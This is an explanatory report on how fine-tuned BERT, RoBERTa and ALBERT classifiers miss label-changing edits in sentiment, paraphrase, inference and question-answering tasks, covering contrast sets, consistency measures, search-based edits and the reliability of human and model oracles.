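# How fine-tuned BERT-type models miss changes of meaning in sentiment, paraphrase, inference and question-answering tasks

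## What does it mean for a text classifier to miss a change of meaning?

A text classifier is a program that gives a piece of writing one label from a fixed set. For example, it might label a film review as positive or negative, or label two questions as asking the same thing or not. After 2018, researchers commonly built such classifiers from BERT, a neural network from Google that learns general patterns of English from a large body of text before being trained for a particular task. These classifiers score well on standard tests, but they often give the same label after a small edit to the text has made that label wrong.

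Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, give an example from the question-and-answer website Quora. Their version of BERT, trained to detect duplicate questions, correctly labels "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" and "What's the main difference between digital and analog?" as duplicates, with a probability of 92.2%. Changing "difference" to "sameness" in the first question reverses its meaning, but the model still labels the pair as duplicates, now with a probability of 97.6%. The edited question is clumsy English, but few readers would take it as a request for the differences.

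### Encoders and fine-tuning

BERT is an encoder, a kind of transformer. A transformer converts each word or word fragment in a text into a list of numbers, called a vector, then updates each vector layer by layer using the others. In an encoder, the vector for "difference" depends on the words both before and after it, whereas in a GPT-type transformer it depends only on the words before it.

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, pretrained their network on about 3.3 billion words from books and the English Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the word pieces at random, hid most of these, and trained the network to predict the originals from the surrounding text. They also trained it to tell whether one passage followed another or came from a different document. The base version of BERT has 12 layers and 110 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the large version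 has 24 layers and 340 million parameters.

Most of the research on this failure also covers two later encoders, RoBERTa and ALBERT. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) kept BERT's design but trained it for longer, on 160 gigabytes of text instead of 16, dropped the next-passage exercise and varied which words they hid. In *ALBERT*, Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019) used the same parameters in every layer and shorter vectors for the incoming words, which cut the base version from 108 million parameters to 12 million. They also replaced the next-passage exercise with a harder one, telling whether two consecutive passages are in the right order. A network trained on BERT's exercise did no better than chance on ALBERT's, apparently because it could solve BERT's just by detecting a mismatch of topic.

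Pretraining produces vectors but no labels. To get labels, a researcher adds a small output layer and fine-tunes the model, which means training the whole network further on labelled examples of one task. In classification, BERT's input begins with a special marker, and the output layer uses only that marker's final vector, C. With K possible labels, the output layer is a table of weights W with K rows, and the probabilities of the labels are softmax(CWᵀ). The layer multiplies C by each row of W to get one score per label, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The 97.6% in the Quora example is one of these probabilities. It reflects how far one score is above the other, and the formula doesn't ensure that it matches the real chance that the label is correct.

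When a task involves two texts, BERT receives both as one sequence with a separator between them, so each word of one text can affect the vectors of the other. Nothing in the network's design prevents information about how the texts match or differ from reaching the output layer.

### Four tasks and eight datasets

In sentiment analysis, a model classifies the opinion of a text's author as positive or negative. In paraphrase identification, the model decides whether two texts mean the same thing. In natural language inference, it decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For instance, if employers are still driving, it follows that they have continued to operate motor vehicles. In extractive question answering, the model answers a question by selecting a span of words from a passage.

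| Dataset | Material | Output |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 67,000 training sentences from film reviews | positive or negative |
| IMDb | whole film reviews, far longer than SST-2's sentences | positive or negative |
| MRPC | 3,700 training pairs of sentences from online news | equivalent or not |
| QQP | 364,000 training pairs of questions from Quora | duplicate or not |
| SNLI | 570,000 sentence pairs with image captions as premises | entailment, contradiction or neutral |
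| MNLI | 393,000 training pairs with premises from ten sources, including speech, fiction and government reports | entailment, contradiction or neutral |
| SQuAD 1.1 | over 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages | a span of the passage |
| SQuAD 2.0 | the SQuAD 1.1 material plus 53,775 unanswerable questions | a span, or "no answer" |

SST-2, MRPC, QQP and MNLI are part of *GLUE*, a benchmark that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled from existing datasets and on which many papers report results. Of its two paraphrase sets, MRPC contains mostly equivalent pairs (68%) and QQP mostly non-duplicates (63%). Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) introduced SNLI in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. They gave paid online workers a caption as the premise and had them write hypotheses to fit the three labels. *Lost in Inference* (2024) explains that MNLI's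 makers followed much the same procedure with a wider range of texts.

Question answering needs a different output layer, because the answer is a span of the text. Fine-tuning trains two new vectors, S for the start of an answer and E for its end. If Tᵢ is the final vector of word i, the probability that the answer starts there is e^(S·Tᵢ) divided by the sum of e^(S·Tⱼ) over all words j of the passage. A span from word i to word j gets the score S·Tᵢ + E·Tⱼ, and the model returns the span with the highest score. This is enough for SQuAD 1.1 (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), where every question has its answer in the passage. For SQuAD 2.0, Devlin and colleagues treated "no answer" as a span that begins and ends on the opening marker, with the score S·C + E·C, where C is the marker's final vector. The model returns an answer from the passage only if the best span's score exceeds the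 "no answer" score by a set threshold.

The unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 are closely related to undersensitivity. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, asked workers to write questions that stay on the passage's topic and have a plausible but wrong answer in it. Of the 100 questions they inspected, 20% used an antonym, 21% swapped a name, number or date, and 9% used a negation. For example, one passage says the extinction of the dinosaurs led to the spread of the rainforests, and the question asks what led to the rainforests' decline. A model fine-tuned on SQuAD 2.0 has therefore seen thousands of examples in which a single word decides whether the passage answers the question. Another 7% of the sample was answerable, so some of the official labels are wrong.

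### Undersensitivity and oversensitivity

Let f be the model, so that f(x) is its prediction for an input x. Let O be an oracle, meaning whatever decides the correct label: a person, a rule or another model. Let x′ be an edited version of x. The model is undersensitive to the edit if

f(x′) = f(x) while O(x′) ≠ O(x).

The correct label has changed and the prediction has not. Oversensitivity reverses both relations:

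f(x′) ≠ f(x) while O(x′) = O(x).

The Quora pair shows both faults in one model. When Chen and colleagues replaced "digital" with "digitized" in the first question, which hardly changes its meaning and doesn't affect the correct label, the prediction flipped to non-duplicate with a probability of 92.3%. Yet the model kept its prediction when a decisive word changed. A model can therefore miss a change of meaning even though it reacts strongly to minor changes in wording.

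Chen and colleagues add two conditions to the definition. The edited input must come from a fixed set of permitted edits, which in their case replace one word with an antonym from the lexical database WordNet. The model must also have labelled the original input correctly, f(x) = O(x). Without this second condition, a test would count some correct predictions as failures. An unchanged prediction must be wrong if the original prediction was right and the edit changes the correct label. But if the original prediction was wrong, the change of label may make it right, and always does in a task with only two labels.

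Undersensitivity is a property of two inputs taken together, so a single wrong answer cannot establish it. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) shows that the same wrong answer can count as undersensitivity or oversensitivity, depending on which input one starts from. BERT wrongly labels the pair with "sameness" a duplicate, which is undersensitivity if one starts from the original pair. But suppose one had started from a pair with "similarity" in that place, and BERT had correctly labelled it non-duplicate. Changing "similarity" to "sameness" would then have changed a prediction that should have stayed the same, which is oversensitivity.

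A function is invariant to an edit if its output stays the same. Any useful classifier must be invariant to many edits, since it maps endless possible texts onto two or three labels. The word "invariance" causes some confusion because this behaviour is desirable when the edit is a paraphrase but a fault when the edit changes the correct label. The model's output is unchanged in both cases, so telling them apart requires an oracle that gives the correct label for the edited text.

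Researchers have given this fault several names, including "overstability" and "excessive invariance". Chen and colleagues call examples of it "obstinate" and examples of the opposite fault "fickle". This report uses the terms "undersensitivity", "oversensitivity" and "label-changing edit". The last is safer than "semantic edit" because Jacobsen and colleagues define a semantic change as one that alters the oracle's label, whereas in work on language "semantic" usually refers to meaning in general.

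### A change of meaning need not change the label

Many different meanings share the same label, so a text's meaning can change without changing its correct label. Replacing "a moving drama" with "a moving comedy" changes what the reviewer asserts, but the review is still positive, so a sentiment classifier that keeps its prediction has not made an error. Even swapping a word for its antonym can leave the correct label unchanged. Chen and colleagues give the example of the premise "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun" and the hypothesis "we should have some outdoor activities". If "great" becomes "bad", the advice becomes odd, but it is still to go out, so the hypothesis still follows.

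How often the label stays the same after a word is replaced with its antonym depends on the task and the starting label. The replacement usually makes duplicate questions no longer duplicates, but it is unlikely to turn two unrelated questions into duplicates. A neutral hypothesis often stays neutral when its adjectives are replaced with antonyms. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues edited only duplicate pairs in QQP and did not edit neutral pairs in MNLI. Their oracle is in effect the rule that substituting an antonym in one of the remaining pairs changes the label, and they acknowledge that this rule sometimes fails.

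Edits are more likely to change the correct output in question answering, since the answer normally depends on the details of the question, but some edits leave the answer unchanged. Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, replaced named entities in SQuAD 2.0 questions, such as people and places, with others of the same type. In a question about a carriage fee, their procedure also treated "annual" as an entity and replaced it with "every year", so a model that still gave the same fee was right. SQuAD 1.1 presents a different problem, because a model fine-tuned on it cannot mark a question as unanswerable. If an edit makes a question unanswerable, the model must still return some span, and the original answer is no worse a choice than any other.

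Tests of oversensitivity have the opposite problem, because a synonym meant to preserve the meaning can change it. If "the whole race of human kind" becomes "the whole competition of human kind", for example, a changed prediction may be justified.

### How the idea developed

In the mid-2010s, most research on deliberately misleading inputs concerned images. Researchers altered a photograph's pixels too slightly for a person to notice, and the classifier's label changed. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, argued that language models had the opposite weakness, which they called overstability. A model may treat similar-looking sentences as the same even when they state different facts, such as that Tesla moved to Chicago in 1880 and that Tadakatsu moved there in 1881. To expose this, they added a misleading sentence to the end of SQuAD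 passages. Asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, one model correctly answered John Elway, but it answered Jeff Dean once the passage also said that a Jeff Dean "had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV". Across sixteen models, all older than BERT, the average F1 score, which measures the overlap between predicted and correct answers, fell from 75% to 36%.

This is oversensitivity by the formal definition, because the correct answer stayed the same and the prediction changed. Jia and Liang's name for it makes sense when we look at individual sentences, because the model treated a sentence that resembles the answer sentence as though it answered the question. Their experiment is therefore evidence of undersensitivity, but the evidence is indirect because they never changed the correct answer to see whether the prediction would change too.

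In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly deleted the least important word of an input, as estimated from the model's own calculations, for as long as the prediction stayed the same. The question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", and the model still answered "Colorado Springs experiments", with its confidence up from 0.78 to 0.91. This result fits the definition badly because O(x′) has to be a label other than O(x), and the question "did" has no correct answer.

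Edits that leave a readable sentence avoid that difficulty. Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, tested two systems that write replies to requests for technical help with the Ubuntu operating system. They used "Should-Not-Change" edits, such as paraphrases and grammatical slips, and "Should-Change" edits, which negated a verb or replaced a word with its antonym, such as "install" with "uninstall". After a "Should-Change" edit, a good system's score against the original reply should drop. Neither system's score dropped significantly. One scored 5.94 on technical verbs with the original requests and 6.06 with the negated ones.

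Scores this low, on a scale that runs to 100, have little room to fall, although extra training on negated requests later lowered the figure to 5.01. The system's replies did change when requests were negated. On a measure of textual similarity where 1 means identical, replies before and after negation scored 0.69, compared with 0.71 for a harmless swap of neighbouring words. Negation thus altered the replies about as much as the swap did, which suggests that the system responded to the changed wording without recognising how "not" changes the meaning of a request.

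Jacobsen and colleagues reached the same idea in work on images that year. They built an image classifier that can run backwards, from its internal numbers to a picture. They combined the numbers that determine the label of one image with all the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network in reverse. The result looked like the second image, yet the classifier gave it the same probabilities as the first across all 1,000 categories. They found similar failures in a conventional image classifier and traced the problem partly to the standard training objective. Their definition of the fault can be stricter than the one used for text, because it may require every output probability, or even the values in an inner layer, to stay the same, rather than just the predicted label.

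Welbl and colleagues tested BERT for this failure in reading comprehension and named it undersensitivity. They objected to testing models on fragments such as "did", because nobody can say how a model should respond to them, so they searched for complete alternative questions that the passage does not answer. They counted a failure only if the model kept its old answer and gave it a higher probability. When asked what Fort Caroline was renamed after a Spanish attack, BERT-large, fine-tuned on SQuAD 2.0, correctly answered "San Mateo" with 98% confidence. They then replaced relevant details of the question with irrelevant ones, so that the passage no longer contained an answer. The model again answered "San Mateo", with 99% confidence, although "no answer" was one of the outputs it had been trained to give.

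## How is the failure measured, and why does accuracy not show it?

Accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model labels correctly. It scores each input separately, but detecting undersensitivity requires comparing the model's outputs on two inputs. Accuracy would reflect the failure only if the test set contained many pairs that differ in one decisive word, and ordinary test sets rarely do. Film reviews and Quora questions cover thousands of different things, so two of them would match in all but one word only by coincidence.

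A model can therefore ignore the decisive word and still do well if something else in the text predicts the label. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) attribute this to systematic gaps in the data. In SNLI, for example, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" often appear in contradictions but almost never in entailments. These words have nothing to do with entailment, so the pattern must come from the habits of the people who wrote the sentences. A model that avoids the label "entailment" whenever "cat" appears gains accuracy in training. It also gains accuracy on the test set, because the same people wrote both, and more test data from the same source would have the same gap.

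Their most striking case comes from parsing, which means working out which words in a sentence belong together. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the "with" phrase describes the talks, but in "They demanded talks with great urgency", it describes the demanding. A parser built on ELMo, a predecessor of BERT, attached 95.7% of words correctly on a standard test, but it got both sentences right in only 17.3% of 150 such pairs. There are only two sensible attachments, so the parser must usually have chosen one from the words before "with", regardless of what followed. An ordinary test set would rarely expose this, because few three-word sequences like "demanded talks with" occur in it twice.

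Scoring inputs one at a time also gives credit to a model that ignores the edit. If the two inputs in each pair have different correct labels and the model gives both inputs one of those labels, its accuracy is 50% even though it never gets a whole pair right. *Lost with a Map* (2026) reports a result close to this extreme for the chat model Qwen-7B-IT. In pairs of conversations with different currently valid values, the model chose the right value for 43.4% of single items but for both members of only 2.7% of pairs.

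### Contrast sets

Gardner and colleagues added the missing neighbours of test inputs by hand. Let x be a test input, d a measure of the distance between two texts, and ε a small number. The local decision boundary around x is the set of all (x′, y′) with d(x, x′) < ε, where y′ is the correct label of x′. A contrast set is any sample from this set, and its makers usually choose inputs whose labels differ from that of x. Gardner and colleagues left how to measure distance and draw the sample to the judgement of experts, preferably the people who made the dataset.

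The experts first list the abilities the dataset is meant to test, then take examples from the test set and make small edits related to those abilities. For DROP, a reading comprehension dataset that requires counting, sorting and arithmetic, they changed "shortest" to "longest" in questions and swapped the dates of events in passages. They did not consult a model while editing, because examples chosen to make one model fail may reflect only that model's particular weaknesses. Most edits took one to three minutes, so a thousand took 17 to 50 hours.

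Models did worse on the edited examples in all ten datasets. BERT's accuracy on film reviews, for instance, fell from 93.8% to 84.2%, and RoBERTa's on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, fell from 86.1% to 71.1%. To check whether the edited examples were simply harder or badly labelled, team members who had not written them took the test on four of the datasets. On three, their scores fell by 0.4 to 3.0 points. On Quoref, where the reader must work out which person or thing a phrase refers to, their scores fell by 6.8 points, compared with 15.1 for the model. Some of the model's drop on Quoref is therefore probably due to harder or badly labelled questions.

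Nobody can write out every possible edit to an example, so a contrast set can reveal a model's errors near that example but can't rule out others. Gardner and colleagues therefore treat a good score as an upper bound on how well the model follows the correct labels.

### What each measure divides by

Suppose a researcher has 100 pairs in a two-label task, each with an original input and an edited version that has the other label. The model labels 90 originals and 70 edited versions correctly, and gets both right in 65 pairs. The table shows the four commonly used measures for this example.

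| Measure | What it counts | What it divides by | Result here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on edited inputs | edited inputs with the right label | all edited inputs | 70% |
| Consistency | groups with every member right | all groups | 65% |
| Unchanged-prediction rate | edits after which the prediction stays the same | edited versions of inputs the model first got right | 28% |
| Rate found by search | inputs for which at least one edit goes unnoticed | all inputs searched | depends on the search budget |

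The two accuracies alone do not determine consistency. It can't exceed 70%, because only 70 edited versions are right, and it can't be below 60%, because at most ten of those 70 can be paired with the ten wrong originals. If it is 65%, the model got the original right and the edited version wrong in 25 pairs. In a two-label task, this means it kept its prediction after the edit for 25 of the 90 inputs it first got right, a failure rate of 28%. The rate would be 33% if consistency were 60%, and 22% if it were 70%.

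In five of the remaining ten pairs, the model was right only on the edited version. It kept its prediction there too, but the edit made that prediction correct. In the other five, the model changed its prediction and was wrong both times. Dividing all unchanged predictions by all pairs would give 30% instead of 28%, and would count five correct answers as failures.

The same bounds apply to published results. PERSPECTRUM is a dataset in which the model decides whether a statement supports or opposes a claim. Gardner and colleagues report that RoBERTa scored 90.3% on the original test set and 85.7% on 217 edited examples, each made from a different original. If those 217 originals were about as easy as the rest of the test set, consistency had to lie between 76% and 86%. It was 78.8%, which implies that RoBERTa kept its prediction after the edit on about 13% of the examples it had first got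 right.

When a task has more than two possible answers, a model can get the edited input wrong without repeating its original answer, so unchanged predictions have to be counted separately. *PACT* (2026) reports this count for a language model that makes one-token decisions, such as filling in a yes/no or multiple-choice field. The model answered both inputs correctly in 67% of 162 pairs and gave both the same answer in 39 pairs, or 24%. Those 39 made up about three-quarters of the pairs with any mistake.

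Consistency also depends on the size of the groups. The BoolQ contrast sets have nearly five edits per original, so the model must answer about six questions correctly for a group to count. RoBERTa did this for 59.0% of the groups. If its mistakes had fallen at random, the figure would have been about 17%, so they must have been concentrated in certain groups. Even so, 59.0% on groups of six is not directly comparable to 59.0% on pairs.

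### Separating missed edits from ordinary mistakes

Some predictions stay unchanged for reasons other than the model missing the edit. In a two-label task, a model that gets just one member of a pair wrong gives both members the same label. A model that considered every word but made random mistakes on 10% of inputs would therefore have an unchanged-prediction rate of 10%. In the worked example, the evidence of undersensitivity is the gap between 28% and the 10% error rate on the originals.

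Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, use a similar baseline. If mistakes on the two members of a pair are independent, consistency should equal the product of the two accuracies, which is 63% in the worked example. They tested four current language models on 2,438 pairs, each made up of a film review and a version that people had minimally edited to reverse its sentiment. The share of pairs with both members right was within 0.8 percentage points of the product, for example 87.7% against 87.9%. They conclude that this share adds little once both accuracies are known. However, the models classified about 92% to 95% of the reviews correctly, so consistency had little room to vary. The comparison also needs the accuracy on edited inputs, which an ordinary test doesn't measure.

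Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, propose "relative consistency", which compares a model's consistency with the values possible for an equally accurate model. A score of 100% means the model is as consistent as its accuracy allows. Applying the measure to earlier results sometimes changed how models compared on consistency.

Comparing accuracy before and after the edits is simpler but can be misleading. In a two-label task, a model that ignored every label-changing edit would fall from 90% accuracy to 10%. A model that started at 60% would fall only to 40%, even though it also ignored every edit. In both cases, predictions that were wrong before the edits become correct, which offsets part of the drop.

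Many predictions can change while accuracy barely moves. In *Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models*, Verma, Lal and colleagues (2023) took examples from three early entailment challenges and paraphrased the premise, the hypothesis or both without changing the meaning. This gave 1,126 pairs of original and paraphrased examples, which the models labelled "entailed" or "not entailed". BERT scored 72.1% on the originals and 72.6% on the paraphrases, but it changed 9.5% of its predictions, or about 107. Roughly 51 of these went from right to wrong and 56 from wrong to right, so they almost cancelled out. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 82.6% while it changed 8.0% of its predictions, about 52 for the worse and 38 for the better.

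These changes are oversensitivity, but they also affect tests of whether a model misses changes of meaning. A model that sometimes changes its prediction after a harmless rewording will sometimes do so after a label-changing edit merely because the wording changed, and the test will count this as a success. *Compared to What?* (2026) therefore uses paraphrases as a baseline when measuring the effect of an edit on prompted language models. RoBERTa changed 5.5% of its originally correct predictions in Verma and colleagues' test, so the correction for that model would be modest.

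### Rates found by search

The first three measures apply a fixed set of edits to each input, often just one. A search tries many edits and counts the input as a failure if any of them works. Welbl and colleagues searched for altered SQuAD 2.0 questions for which BERT would give its original answer with a higher probability. Their failure rate excludes questions for which BERT originally predicted "no answer". At each step, the search tries up to η randomly chosen replacements on each question it is working on and keeps the five most promising results. It stops when it succeeds or after ρ steps. It therefore tries at most 5 × ρ × η altered questions for each original, or 7,680 when ρ is 6 and η is 256.

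The reported failure rate depends heavily on this budget. When Welbl and colleagues replaced words with others of the same grammatical class, such as "patronized" with "betrayed", one step with η = 32 found a failure for more than 60% of questions. Larger budgets raised this to 95% for the same model.

The measured failure rate rises with the number of edits the search can try. If the model has a 5% chance of missing each candidate edit, independently of the others, the chance that it misses none of the 32 is 0.95³², or about 19%, so the search finds a failure 81% of the time. Testing the same model with one random edit per input would give a failure rate of 5%. With 160 candidates, the searched rate would be above 99.9%.

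Real candidates are not independent, so one kind of rate can't be converted into the other. At the opposite extreme, the model might miss every edit to 5% of the questions and notice every edit to the rest. The average rate would again be 5%, but the searched rate would stay at 5% however many edits one tried. The results of Welbl and colleagues lie between these extremes, and they found that a question with one successful edit often had several. A searched rate helps in judging how a model would cope with someone trying to fool it. It can't be compared with an average rate from another paper, or even with a searched rate from a search that tried a different number of edits.

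The term "attack success rate" can hide this difference. Chen and colleagues use it for their antonym edits, which they also find by search, starting with the words that most influence the prediction. The number of possible edits depends on how many words in the two sentences have antonyms in WordNet, so a longer pair gives the search more chances to find a failure.

Tests of oversensitivity can have the same property. In *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024) made five paraphrases of each hypothesis and counted a failure if any of them changed the model's label. RoBERTa-large failed on 11.6% of the MNLI examples it had first got right. The rate would presumably have been lower with one paraphrase per example.

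### Generating contrast sets by rule

Searches and large test sets need more edits than experts can write. *Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2020) automates the editing for natural language inference. LIT uses a hand-built grammar of English to convert a sentence into a formal representation of its structure and meaning. A rule then alters the representation, for example by changing the tense, and the grammar generates sentences that express the result. If there are several, LIT keeps the one to which the language model GPT-2 assigns the highest probability.

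Another set of rules assigns the new label. For example, "Alice is driving a car" contradicts "Alice is playing piano", but "Alice may be driving a car" does not, so the label becomes neutral. It also becomes neutral when one sentence is put in the future tense and the other in the past. Other edits, such as putting both sentences in the passive, don't change the label. The table gives the accuracy of RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned on MNLI, before and after five kinds of edit.

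| Edit | Label under the rules | Originals | Edited versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence to the future, second to the past | neutral | 93.2% | 5.4% |
| First sentence to the past, second to the future | neutral | 91.6% | 42.0% |
| "May" added to the premise | neutral | 90.9% | 15.1% |
| Both sentences reworded as "It is Alice who…" | same as before | 91.9% | 85.2% |
| Both sentences made passive | same as before | 95.3% | 91.0% |

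RoBERTa did fairly well on the new sentence structures but badly on the edits that changed the label. The 5.4% in the first row is 12 right answers out of 221. Some of the apparent errors may come from faults in the rules that assigned the labels. For instance, "Alice died" still contradicts "Alice will be eating", despite the difference in tense. When three experts checked 100 edited pairs, they agreed with the assigned label for 92% of the label-preserving edits but only 76% of the label-changing ones. But if about three-quarters of the labels are right, a model that handled tense correctly should have scored far above 5.4%.

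The accuracies don't show how many predictions stayed the same, because a model with three labels could have switched from entailment to contradiction and still been wrong. Li and colleagues define LIT's "consistency" score as how often a model gives both versions the same label, whether or not that label is right. This differs from Gardner and colleagues' measure, and a high score would be a fault on edits that change the correct label. The scores Li and colleagues report for such edits fit their definition poorly, so the accuracies are a safer guide.

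RoBERTa may have done badly because it had seen few such sentences. Only about 3% of the MNLI sentences that LIT could analyse are in the future tense, and 0.6% contain "may" in the relevant sense. After Li and colleagues added LIT's edits to the training data, accuracy rose to 99.1% on the edits in the first row and on those with "may", with no loss on the originals. They acknowledge that the model might just have learned to associate "may" and mismatched tenses with the neutral label.

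LIT could transform only about a fifth of the pairs in SNLI and MNLI. The grammar is more likely to fail on complicated sentences, so the resulting test probably contains too many simple ones.

### Who decides that the label has changed?

The disagreement between LIT's rules and the experts matters because every measure of undersensitivity depends on its oracle. Suppose that 10% of a test's edits leave the correct label unchanged, and that the model correctly keeps its prediction on 95% of those. If the test reports an unchanged-prediction rate of 28%, the true rate on the edits that do change the label is (0.28 − 0.10 × 0.95) / 0.90, or about 21%. Roughly a quarter of the reported rate would come from the oracle's errors.

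People are the usual standard for checking the other oracles, but they need to be asked whether the label is still correct, not only whether the meaning is similar. Verma and colleagues had crowd workers select paraphrases that were similar in meaning to the originals, then checked the labels themselves and found that the correct label had changed in 52 of the 1,178 remaining pairs. People also disagree about labels, especially when the edited text is awkward.

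Antonym lists take almost no effort to use and can supply edits for a whole dataset. But Chen and colleagues don't report how often their antonym rule fails, so an unknown share of the unchanged predictions they count are correct. Named-entity swaps are easier to justify in question answering, because a passage that answers a question about Italy rarely answers the same question about Las Vegas. When Welbl and colleagues checked successful attacks by hand, they judged 84% of the entity swaps valid, but only 51% of the part-of-speech swaps.

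Arakelyan and colleagues accepted a paraphrase only if the model under test predicted that it and the original hypothesis entailed each other. Two people who checked 100 of the accepted pairs considered 99% equivalent. This filter works for oversensitivity, because a model that then labels the two hypotheses differently contradicts its own prediction. It wouldn't work for undersensitivity, because a model that doesn't distinguish "difference" from "sameness" may well predict that the two versions are equivalent, and the filter would then discard the examples on which the model fails.

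Using a separate language model as the judge avoids that circularity, but such judges have been unreliable. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had five language models edit news items, film-review sentences and SNLI pairs to change their labels, then compared the verdicts of 15 judge models with those of 90 people. Even the best judge's estimate of the share of labels that had changed was off by an average of 22.8 percentage points. BERT and RoBERTa, fine-tuned on each task, were among the most accurate classifiers on the original data but often among the worst judges of the edits. Human verdicts also varied, with an agreement score of 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

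Newer judges also miss errors. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna on pairs of sentences that differ in grammatical acceptability. When asked to pick the better sentence in 348 English pairs, the three models agreed with the human majority on about 94% to 95%, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But they caught only 9% to 20% of the pairs whose official label people rejected, whereas a single person caught 47%. Because most of the labels were right, a judge could miss the faulty ones and still agree with people very often, much as a classifier can have high accuracy while missing edits that change the meaning.

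Only 19 English pairs were rejected, and judging grammar is a different task from judging whether an edit changes a label. Tang and Qu's other finding is more worrying for automatic test filtering. Across English and Quebec French, their main judge tended to reject pairs that people accepted but other language models got wrong. Removing the rejected pairs raised the tested models' accuracy by 5.6 points, while removing the same number at random had no effect.

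In *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026), two language models judged 529 edits that people had made to reviews to change the opinion of the food or service. A stricter filter, which required both judges to approve an edit, removed 84% of the edits that had failed to change the label. It also removed half of those that had succeeded, partly because of clumsy wording or other changes of meaning. The edits that pass such a filter may be easier than the ones it removes.

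Errors in the oracle do the most damage when combined with a search. Suppose that 2% of candidate edits leave the correct label unchanged, and that a flawless model rightly keeps its prediction on all of them. With 32 independent candidates per input, about 48% of inputs will have at least one such edit. If every unchanged prediction counts as a failure, the model will appear to fail on nearly half of its inputs. Welbl and colleagues also require the model's probability for its prediction to rise, which would exclude some of these false alarms but not all, because a correct prediction can also become more probable.

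## Do sentiment classifiers notice when the opinion words are reversed?

Reversing one opinion word in a film review may not change the correct label, because a review usually contains several words that express the same verdict. In a sentence as short as "the movie was good", replacing "good" with "bad" changes the label from positive to negative. In *Geometry matters*, Datta, Kumar and colleagues (2020) tested a classifier on a longer review that opens with "I couldn't stand this movie" and closes with the reviewer's vow never to watch it again. They changed "worst" to "excellent" in a sentence that called it the worst movie the reviewer had seen in a long time. The edited review contradicts itself but is still negative, so a classifier that still labels it negative is right.

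Suppose a classifier scores every positive word +1 and every negative word −1, then adds up the scores. A review with n positive words and no negative ones gets a total of n, and replacing k of those words with antonyms lowers the total to n − 2k. The total stays above zero until half of the words have been replaced, so a review with nine positive words still has a positive total after four replacements. BERT doesn't simply add up words, and readers give an overall verdict more weight than a remark about the costumes. But any classifier that uses all the evidence in a review will rightly keep the same prediction after some words are replaced with antonyms.

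### Antonyms in "easy" reviews

Datta and colleagues wanted to find the reviews on which a classifier's prediction is most fragile. Let η be a small change to the vectors that represent a review's words. The model's probabilities then change by an amount roughly proportional to ηᵀGη, where G is the Fisher information matrix. The largest eigenvalue of G, λmax, measures how much the probabilities change when η points in the most sensitive direction. Datta and colleagues call reviews with a high λmax difficult and those with a low λmax easy.

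They then took some difficult and some easy reviews, estimated how much each word had contributed to the prediction, and replaced influential words by hand. In difficult reviews, replacing one word could change the prediction. In one of these, replacing "exciting" with either "boring" or "extraordinary" changed the prediction, so the reversal of meaning can't be the whole reason. In easy reviews, the prediction stayed the same even when they replaced four or more influential words with antonyms at once.

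Datta and colleagues give no human labels for the edited versions of the easy reviews, so it is unclear whether the edits really reversed the sentiment. They do print a few examples. One negative review now calls the film one of the "best" ever and its plot "comprehensible" and "brilliantly" presented. But it still calls the film a "turkey" and a "waste of celluloid", and most readers would surely label it negative. The test on these reviews, like the one with "excellent", used a convolutional network, an older design than BERT.

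The example for BERT is harder to judge. It is a positive review of a television show, edited so that the reviewer hates the show more with every viewing, finds the cast terrible and the writing bad, and hates every character. Yet the review still begins by calling it "the best and most original show seen in years" and complains that the network cancelled it too soon. A person forced to choose might well say "negative", but the text is too muddled to have a definite label, so it is doubtful that BERT's unchanged prediction counts as a failure.

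The method makes such outcomes likely. Datta and colleagues replaced only words with a high estimated influence on the model's prediction, which left "boredom" in one negative review. They also chose reviews that the model probably already classified with high confidence. With two labels, λmax equals p(1 − p)g², where p is the probability of "positive" and g is the length of the gradient of the difference between the two labels' scores. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.001 when p is 0.999, which is about 250 times smaller. Easy reviews will therefore tend to have many words expressing the same sentiment, so replacing four of them with antonyms matters least there. The experiment also provides only examples, so we can't use it to estimate how often BERT fails.

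### Reviews that people rewrote

A better test has people change only as much of a review as they need to reverse its sentiment. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) did this in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They used 2,500 IMDb reviews, half of them positive, chosen after excluding the longest fifth. They paid online workers 65 cents per revision to make the opposite label apply while keeping the text coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. Two workers revised each review. The researchers inspected every revision, rejected about 2%, and picked one acceptable version of each review at random. This left 1,707 pairs for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing.

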